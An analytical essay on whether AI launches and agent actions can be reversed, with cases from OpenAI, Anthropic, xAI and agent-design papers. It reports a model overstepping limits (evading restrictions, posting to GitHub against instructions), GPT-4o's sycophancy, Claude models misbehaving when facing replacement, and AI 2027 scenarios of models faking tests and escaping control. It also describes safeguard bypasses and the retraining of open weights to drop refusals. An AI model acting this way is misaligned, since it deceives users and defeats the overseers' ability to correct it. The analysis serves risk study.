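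OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an episode in which the doctrine worked roughly as intended. During limited internal use, a model that can work alone for very long periods got round restrictions and took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. In a replay of some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

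OpenAI couldn't restore everything, though. In one incident, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. It was told to report the result only on the company's Slack, but it posted the method publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The post hurt nobody, but closing it would have recovered just as little if it had contained something dangerous.

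OpenAI also learned all this without offering the model to the public. The episode is good evidence for using a system in small, closely watched steps, but little evidence for quick public launches.

OpenAI has since become more worried about those early steps as well. It did the most to popularise learning by release, but no longer treats that approach as sufficient for the most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A September essay on OpenAI's site called for "extreme caution" and promised that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve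 themselves.

### Review that spreads

The complaint about review is close to Bezos's warning about large companies. Andreessen complains of "vetocracy", where too many people can block a decision. Vance warned of the same effect across an industry, saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025).

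Reviewing every decision can cost more than the harm it prevents. A hypothetical company makes 200 decisions a year about models and agents. Ten of them would cause an average of $8m of lasting harm each, which a review would prevent, and the other 190 are harmless. Each review costs $0.5m, including the delay. Reviewing all 200 decisions costs $100m and prevents $80m of harm, so the company would do better to review none.

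A company would do even better if it sorted its decisions first. If a rough screening picked out 20 of them, including seven of the dangerous ten, the reviews would cost $10m and prevent $56m of harm. Reviewing nothing would be the better policy only if the screening were very expensive or very inaccurate. So if accelerationists are right that review spreads, companies have a strong reason to classify decisions more carefully, and a much weaker one to stop reviewing them.

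Review can also be scaled back later. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately conservative, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often. That was easy because one company controlled both the monitor and the work, whereas a legislature that finds it has overregulated needs a new majority to change the law.

### Benefits that nobody can give back

Barnett's main argument is about people alive today. He expects AI to speed up medical research and make billions of people richer, and a person who dies before a cure arrives can't benefit from it. He still thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point would not.

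With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by ten percentage points saves 800 million lives on average, and reducing it by one point saves 80 million. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay results in 60 million deaths and a ten-year delay in 600 million. (Barnett puts the ten-year figure at nearly a billion, which is too high at current death rates.) Both of his verdicts follow from these figures, and a delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.75 percentage points per year.

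But AI couldn't prevent every death from its first day. If it prevented one death in ten, the ten-year delay would cause 60 million deaths and prevent 80 million, so Barnett's second verdict would be wrong. The comparison depends on how quickly AI would bring cures as well as on how dangerous it is. Barnett says that people have to settle such questions by investigating the facts. He thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would barely reduce the risk, which amounts to saying that p and q in the waiting rule are both small.

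This arithmetic leaves out future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs faster progress. Barnett replies that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the future wouldn't be empty. Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of today's choices over billions of years. The first reply will persuade only people who think such a civilisation would be worth having. The second appeals to more people, but it doesn't remove the risk to the 8 billion people already alive.

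Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of new technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If that held for an AI model, a delay that cost the company $10m would cost society $500m, and a company that counted only its own losses would underestimate D by a factor of fifty. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's result, by contrast, the firm moves too fast because it ignores harm to others. A real company may ignore both the harm and the benefit to others, and the two omissions may not cancel out.

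For a single launch, $500m would usually be an overestimate. Nordhaus's figure describes past technology in general, and a model that arrives a month late still provides most of its benefits. Many users can also use a rival's model while they wait. The permanent loss falls on people who needed something that month that no other model could provide. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against an industry-wide pause of several years than against three more weeks of testing by one company.

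### A lead that nobody can regain

*Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson told CNN "China will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate AI. Trump's version is "whoever wins AI wins". Both men are themselves claiming irreversibility, because they think America couldn't make up the lost time once it had fallen behind. A country can regain an ordinary lead by working harder the following year, so a short delay would do only modest harm, but Trump's phrase implies that the race has a definite end.

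Supporters of pacing mostly accept that the lead matters. Amodei repeated Trump's phrase after the White House meeting in September, adding that the technology has "very real risks". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who describe both American camps as defenders of US dominance. The camps disagree about whether a slowdown would lose the lead, and for how long.

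This claim is also hard to reconcile with the one about fixing faults in use. If AI will soon be powerful enough to permanently decide which country leads, its faults could do permanent damage too. If it will remain an ordinary technology whose faults engineers can repair as they appear, then a country that loses the lead for six months can probably recover as well. An accelerationist can hold both views by arguing that AI will give countries power over their rivals well before there is a danger of losing control of it, but that specific prediction needs its own evidence.

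### Do mistaken bans last longer than mistaken permissions?

Andreessen trusts markets to deal with bad products, because a seller "either learns and changes when the buyer fails to show, or exits the market". Fortune (2023) pointed out that he hardly mentioned hundreds of years of market crashes. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, had already made a more careful argument of this kind about antitrust, the law against suppressing competition.

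Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) starts from the fact that judges often can't tell whether a business practice helps or harms customers, so they will sometimes ban a good practice and sometimes permit a bad one. He wanted rules that minimise the combined cost of these two errors and of the legal system. Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook* quotes this test in full.

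Easterbrook then argued that the two errors last for different lengths of time. When a court bans a good practice, the ruling becomes a precedent that binds every other firm, so customers may lose the benefits for good. When a court permits a bad practice, the firm can raise its prices, but high prices attract competitors, who bring them down. He concluded that a judge in doubt should lean towards permission. He accepted that competitors might take a long time to arrive and that customers would lose money until they did. He thought the lure of monopoly profits would limit the harm from mistaken permissions more than anything limited the harm from mistaken bans, but, as *The Easterbrook Theorem*, a Yale Law Journal article, explains, he didn't think markets corrected themselves perfectly.

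Suppose that a mistaken ban costs customers $10m a year for 20 years, or $200m in total. A mistaken permission costs them $40m in the first year, but new competitors halve the harm every year after that, so the total approaches $80m. The permission costs four times as much as the ban in the first year, but less than half as much overall. If no competitors arrived and the harm stayed at $40m a year, the permission would cost $800m over 20 years, and the ban would be the smaller mistake.

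Some antitrust scholars doubt that competitors arrive so reliably. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, argues that conservatives in the field wrongly assume that markets correct themselves. He also rejects the idea that a bad precedent outlasts a monopoly. If he is right, the argument for leaning towards permission is weak even in antitrust, the field Easterbrook designed it for.

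Part of the argument applies to AI. If a company releases a chatbot that invents facts, customers will notice and some will switch to a better one, so the company has a reason to fix the fault. This correction works because the people harmed by the fault are the ones who pay for the product.

Competition fails when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as a hospital that loses its records to criminals using an AI model. It may even make such harm worse, since some customers prefer a model with weaker safeguards. Where competition does work, it stops future harm without compensating for past harm. This limit matters far more when the first failure is a pandemic than when it is an overpriced product.

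In many AI cases, mistaken caution also ends sooner than it does in antitrust. A company that delays its own model sets no precedent and can change its mind the next day. The government's restriction of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days. Laws and treaties could last much longer, and Andreessen's example of nuclear power is a serious one. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built that many. People still dispute how far this was due to excessive caution and how far the plants were too expensive, but a country can clearly go without a useful technology for decades. Easterbrook's reasoning is therefore a better argument against permanent legislation than against a company's decision to wait.

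### The gap between internal and public models

Some people who fear an AI takeover also think companies are too quick to hold models back, and their reasons have little to do with markets. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI systems escape human control, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in mid-2026. The post tentatively advises companies not to delay public deployment unless they also slow down development and internal deployment, meaning their own use of the model.

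The argument rests on a simplified account of how an AI takeover might happen. A company starts using an AI system internally to do research by itself and help build a more capable successor, which the company then releases to the public. If the successor has the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to build the next system, and the cycle repeats.

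If a system is capable of taking over, the author argues, a safety check just before its public release will probably come too late. The system might fake good behaviour during tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop its release, or escape from the company. It would also be so useful that competition would push the company to release it. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and, before the public release that precedes the disaster, builds a successor with goals its makers never intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after the last good chance to prevent it.

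Delaying public release leaves outsiders further behind. Suppose a company trains a better model every four months and releases each one eight months after training it. The public will always be using a model two generations behind the newest, which the company's staff are already using to build the next. Outside researchers can't study the unreleased models, and politicians have less reason to act. Power also concentrates in the few organisations that have the best models.

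A company that withholds a model can release it any day, but it can't give outsiders back the months in which they might have noticed a problem, and it may not be able to trace, let alone reverse, what the model contributed to its successor. Such a company could be making both errors at once, by treating a public launch that it could withdraw as irreversible and its own use of the model as routine.

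The author applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. Selected partners had access through Project Glasswing, but the author thinks limited releases miss most of the benefits of public ones. The author tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

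That is a high bar for waiting. Criminals could do billions of dollars of lasting damage with a model that posed no threat to civilisation. Under the waiting rule, the risk of such damage could justify a delay, especially if defenders used the time to repair vulnerable software. The author accepts that the delay had some advantages but doesn't estimate them, so the verdict on Mythos is less convincing than the general warning about the gap.

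The author concedes more about future models. Delaying the first ones that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because early releases also reveal the dangers and give more defenders access to good tools. The effect may also differ between biology and computer security. Attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering defenders much. An alternative is to keep public models well behind the best internal ones permanently, so that defenders always have the advantage. The author thinks this might be the best policy against misuse, but expects it to be expensive and hard to sustain, with a dangerous jump in publicly available capabilities if the company ever abandoned it.

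The author calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Rivals can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, and notes that companies could try to block the model's use for frontier research. Still, the downside is awkward for an argument meant to keep AI progress from outrunning society. A release that speeds up every rival's internal work may narrow the gap at one company while making the dangerous stage arrive sooner everywhere.

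The same reasoning makes the author wary of some safety laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. If that delays the release without restricting internal use, the law could widen the gap, though the author is "far from confident" that such laws do more harm than good. Delaying public release might also be a political step towards slowing internal work, which could make it worth supporting.

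Amodei proposes waiting before using a new model to help build the next one, which would avoid most of this objection because it slows the internal work directly. The AI Futures author goes further, arguing that once models are nearly able to automate AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for that research. Companies then couldn't use a model internally if it was too dangerous to release. The author accepts that such a model might be too dangerous even to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

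## Can a launch be taken back?

In its argument about internal models, AI Futures assumes that a company can withdraw a public one. The extent to which it can depends on what it launched. The cases below run roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest. In one of them, the company had to reverse its removal of a model.

| Step | People reached | When somebody noticed a problem | When the company acted | What remained |
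|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | At most about 500 million a week | Two days after the full rollout | Old version back about two days later | Whatever users had done on its advice |
| Launch of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Unknown | Within three days | On 12 June, the day of the government's order | Code it had written and vulnerabilities it had found |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Hundreds of millions | Within hours | Access back for all paying users within five days | Free users still had no access |
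| Grok's image editing, around January 2026 | Unknown; an estimated 3 million sexualised images | By 5 January | Partial limits on 9 January, tighter ones five days later | Every saved copy |
| Release of gpt-oss, August 2025 | Unknown | – | OpenAI has no means of recall | Every downloaded copy |

### A change in behaviour

ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can replace one without users installing anything. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

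OpenAI probably caused the fault by combining several changes. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

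Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone than with sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the model, which it now says "was the wrong call". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

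The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the model's answers were geared too much toward pleasing them. In the waiting rule, q is the chance that a check finds the fault. For this test, q was close to zero however many people took part. The testers' impressions were vague but had a better chance of revealing the fault.

By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It took about 24 hours over this to avoid causing new faults.

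The rollback repaired the system almost perfectly, but it did nothing for a person who had already sent the angry message. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such people there were, because neither of its accounts of the update gives a number. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, which is an upper limit. If, for example, 200 million people used the update and it pushed one in 100,000 of them into something they regretted, then 2,000 people had losses that the rollback couldn't reverse.

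The episode supports iterative deployment in one respect, since two days of wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. But the delay cost D was tiny, because the older version worked well and few users would have noticed if the update had arrived two weeks later. OpenAI now treats bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and plans to let volunteers try some updates first. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", after expecting this one to be too subtle to announce.

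### A whole model, three days old

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a much bigger step than a rollback, and it came from outside the company. Anthropic attributed the order only to "the US government", but McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that the Department of Commerce issued it on national security grounds. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also attributes the order to the department, and Anthropic's statement of 30 June, reproduced by Willison (2026), says the department lifted the controls. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and applied them to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. The order was lifted after 18 days, and the model returned after 19.

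The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. When the new classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

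If Anthropic is right that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration attack, then even a perfect shutdown of Fable 5 would have prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have switched to one of those models. For the same reason, Fable 5 would have added very little danger when it launched, and the order suspending it would be a fairly clear case of the opposite error.

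That judgement was harder to make on 12 June. Officials had a report that researchers had got past the safeguards of a very capable new model, and Anthropic concedes that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft scores a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

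Officials could at least correct their own decision easily. They restricted the model, looked at the evidence for 18 days and lifted the restriction, which is how a decision-maker ought to use a reversible measure under uncertainty. They may not have needed that long, since a government laboratory could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models fairly quickly.

### A model people had come to rely on

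Fable 5 disappeared three days after its launch. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI gave no notice period. Customers lost access to the older models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and their old conversations reopened in the new model, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

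Users protested within hours. Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5* quotes him admitting that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake". According to Fortune (2025), he also told reporters that OpenAI had learned a lesson about changing a product for so many users at once.

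OpenAI seems to have thought of the change as an upgrade, and so unlikely to leave anyone worse off. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest to find out what people had lost. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's habits, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag, so the percentages can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. But the posts do show two different kinds of reliance. A company can help people who depend on a model for practical reasons by giving them notice and advice on switching, but it is much less clear how notice helps people who are attached to the model as a companion.

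OpenAI tried again in 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. On 29 January it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had taken on some of its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may well be higher, since ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

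The restoration in August had also been less complete than it looked. Wu records that from late September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models. But on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so people used to the GPT-4o of 2025 could get only an older version.

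OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy reliance. The users who most needed protection from GPT-4o may have been among those hurt most by its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) proposes that regulators have a limited period in which to control how such a model behaves, before attachment to it spreads. Its evidence is the first wave of public reaction, which can't establish when that period ends. Still, the protest is evidence against the idea that a company can leave a faulty companion running for a year and then simply switch it off.

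### Keeping the weights

A company can easily make retiring a model partly reversible by keeping its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of every model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It reasoned that some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have interests of their own. It also reported that some Claude models had behaved badly in invented test scenarios when they faced replacement. Anthropic wrote that keeping the weights means "we aren't irreversibly closing any doors".

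Storing a retired model costs little and preserves the option of bringing it back, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to how many Anthropic runs. The company's promise covers only storage, so customers still lose access to a retired model unless Anthropic decides to restore it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic kept that model available to paying users after retiring it on 5 January 2026, without promising the same for other models.

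### Patches, pivots and sunk costs

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), an economics paper, models these differences between launches by dividing releases into patches, which are cheap and easy to reverse, and pivots, which are expensive and harder to reverse. An update to GPT-4o would be a patch, and the move to GPT-5 would be closer to a pivot.

In the model, a firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which drifts up and down at random. The firm does nothing while the state stays between two thresholds. It pays for a patch if the state falls to the lower threshold, and pays more for a pivot if the state rises to the upper one. Each step resets the state to a new level. The firm also controls how often it publishes test results, and it openly stops publishing them around a major step. Buhai thinks the resulting pattern of waiting, patching, waiting and pivoting resembles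 how AI companies release products.

Buhai's *Real Option AI* derives this pattern from assumptions and doesn't measure it. The paper proposes ways to check it, such as seeing whether companies publish fewer and more uniform results just before a big release. If they do, outsiders would know least about a model just before its maker takes the step that is hardest to reverse.

Buhai's model also uses "reversible" in a narrow sense. Buhai studies how debt affects a firm's choices, so reversibility depends on how much it would cost somebody who took over the firm to switch back. The April update was clearly a patch by that standard, and OpenAI reversed it in a day. But the standard leaves out the people who had acted on the chatbot's advice, so a firm that sorted its releases this way would class some launches as safe to reverse even though much of their harm was permanent.

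A second model helps explain why withdrawal becomes more expensive with time. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers a business deciding whether to adopt an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. Full adoption has a sunk cost because the business can't recover what it spends on connecting the system to its data, redesigning work around it and training staff. The more modular its set-up, the more the business gains from later models. If today's best model rates 100 and next year's rates 150, a business that captures 20% of the improvement will be working at 110, while one that captures 80% will be working at 140.

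Faster AI progress can make businesses slower to commit. A business has more reason to wait if better models are coming and it could benefit little from them after adopting now. A pilot is worth running when the lessons are worth more than the pilot costs and the business can abandon it without losing anything else.

The same sunk costs matter if the developer withdraws the model, a case that Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, doesn't consider. Suppose that 1,000 businesses have each spent $200,000 on fitting a model into their work. If 80% of that work carries over to a replacement, withdrawing the model costs them $40m in total. If only 20% carries over, it costs them $160m. If they had all still been running $20,000 pilots, they could have lost at most $20m.

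These costs reduce what a withdrawal saves and give the developer a reason not to withdraw at all, since customers will object and some will leave. The recoverable share r of a launch therefore tends to fall as customers build on the model, even if the off switch works as well as it did on the first day. A developer that wants to keep its launch reversible benefits when customers start with pilots.

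### Images that spread

With GPT-4o and Fable 5, most of the harm fell on customers or would have depended on what a customer did next. With Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the harm was complete as soon as it posted an image. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly.

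The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 65% of the sample was sexualised, or an estimated 3 million images in all. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center used an AI tool to classify the images and didn't look at the requests behind them, so its total includes some images of people who never existed.

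The Center also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children, a figure that Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* repeats. That estimate implies about 101 such images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000, which would still be appalling, to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes by the classifying tool. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000, which treats a middle estimate as a minimum.

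The response was slow compared with how quickly Grok produced the images. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics that found such images in posts from 25 December to 1 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget remarked made the problem a paid feature. X restricted the undressing of real people on 14 January. The Center's estimate implies an average of about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have produced more than a million in the four days between Ofcom's message and the first restriction.

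xAI could switch the feature off, and X could delete posts from its own site. Neither could delete the copies that people had saved or sent elsewhere, or make anyone forget having seen them. Compensation works badly as well, because the people in the photographs had never agreed to deal with xAI and many may not know that the images exist. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, and a European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, almost a year after the images appeared.

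Treating this feature as reversible was plainly the first error. Anybody could have imagined the harm before launch, and a short test with people trying to misuse the feature would very probably have found it. With q near 1 and r near 0, the waiting rule favours delay unless the fault is very unlikely or its harm is small, and neither was true here.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stop people from using the model. On 11 July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had planned to release the following week. He wrote that the company wanted to run more safety tests because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August. People can download them for free and run them on their own hardware, as VentureBeat notes, so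 OpenAI can't know how many people use them or for what.

Safeguards that work for a hosted model are weak once the weights are released. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and add knowledge that OpenAI left out. So the model's behavior on release day matters less than how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

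OpenAI tried to find out by acting as the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, appeared with the models and describes the tests. The researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer security. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For computer security, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared its results with those of other models.

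The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It might have slightly extended what open models could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier beyond those that other developers had already published. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was the right kind of test for a step that nobody can undo. With r at zero, the waiting rule reduces to p × q × L > D, so the decision depends on how likely the fault is, how likely a check is to find it, how bad it would be and how much harm the delay would do. The delay was about three weeks, and developers who wanted an open model in the meantime could use other companies' models. A small chance of serious misuse would have justified that wait.

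The tests still had limits, because OpenAI was judging its own product and could try only the training methods it knew in 2025. Somebody may find a better method next year and apply it to the same weights, and OpenAI will have no way to respond. However, once stronger open models are freely available, an attacker has little reason to prefer the old one, so the extra harm it can do shrinks even without a recall. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if the newer models are safe to publish.

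### GPT-2 and the trouble with hindsight

People who think companies are too cautious often point to GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (learned weights). It said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a replica of the full model in August, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

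GPT-2 is, strictly, a poor example of the opposite error, because OpenAI was correct that it couldn't recall the weights. If it made a mistake, it overestimated how likely or how severe the misuse would be (p or L in the waiting rule, not r). The distinction matters because a company that had misjudged reversibility should ask what it could take back, whereas one that had misjudged the danger should look for better evidence about how people misuse such models.

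The delay lasted almost nine months, and nobody has measured the losses it caused. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost hardly any revenue. Outside researchers had to work with weaker versions, and the Brown graduates spent time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. OpenAI's biggest loss may have been credibility, since people still cite the episode as a reason to ignore later warnings. But if, for example, the full model had a 2% chance of causing $500m of harm, and staged release had a 50% chance of revealing the danger in time, waiting was worth up to $5m. It isn't obvious that the losses from the delay were greater than that.

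The lack of misuse doesn't show that OpenAI's decision was wrong, because someone who put the chance of misuse at 2% would also have expected none. A fair judgement depends on what OpenAI could have known at the time. Some researchers argued then that the danger was exaggerated and that secrecy would hamper their work, and their objections are better evidence against the decision than the lack of misuse in the years that followed.

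The staged release also produced evidence that neither side had at the start. Each smaller version was public for months without causing much trouble, which gave OpenAI a better reason to publish the next. That argument for waiting became much weaker on 22 August, when the replica appeared and anyone could download a model of that size, but OpenAI waited another eleven weeks to publish its own.

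## Can an AI agent's actions be undone?

OpenAI can't recall GPT-2 or gpt-oss because other people have copies. An agent usually runs on computers that its developer or owner controls, so somebody can nearly always stop it. But the emails it has sent, its payments and its file deletions are much harder to undo.

### Resetting the agent

An agent built on a language model works from a running text of its instructions, its reasoning and the results of its actions so far. Deleting the end of this text returns the agent exactly to an earlier step. This resets what *Revisable by Design* calls the agent's epistemic state, but doesn't undo the agent's changes to everything else, which the paper calls the world state.

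If an agent pays an invoice at step 12 and its owner resets it to step 10, the reset restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't return the money. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it may pay the invoice twice. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and using it to limit what an agent may retry after a reset.

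*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. Its main conclusion is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A more capable model may plan better, but it can't unsend an email. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, since no algorithm can undo an action that has no inverse and no acceptable substitute. But the conclusion is useful to developers because it means they should improve the agent's tools as well as the agent. For example, an email tool that holds every message for ten minutes gives the agent or its owner time to cancel. The paper also recommends leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

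When a user changes an instruction, the paper's rule is that the agent should find the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new instruction and return to the point just before it. Suppose an agent arranging a conference books a venue at step 4 and a caterer at step 9, and the user asks for a different caterer at step 12. The agent should cancel the caterer and resume from step 8. Going back to before step 4 would needlessly undo the venue booking.

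In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this rule produced results about as good as starting from scratch and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated, and each came labeled with its correct reversibility class, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent's labels are wrong.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?*, from November 2026, offers a more detailed set of labels. In its scheme, an action that changes something counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, there is authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

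| Class | Meaning | Everyday example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up a train time | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
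| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a customer list to the wrong company | Never act without a person's authorisation |

The two papers disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* classes a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Each classification fits some emails. A correction works well if the first message gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's medical records. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer for secrets, but it treats even the most trivial message to a customer as irreversible. An agent that follows it makes this opposite error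 many times a day and has to ask permission each time.

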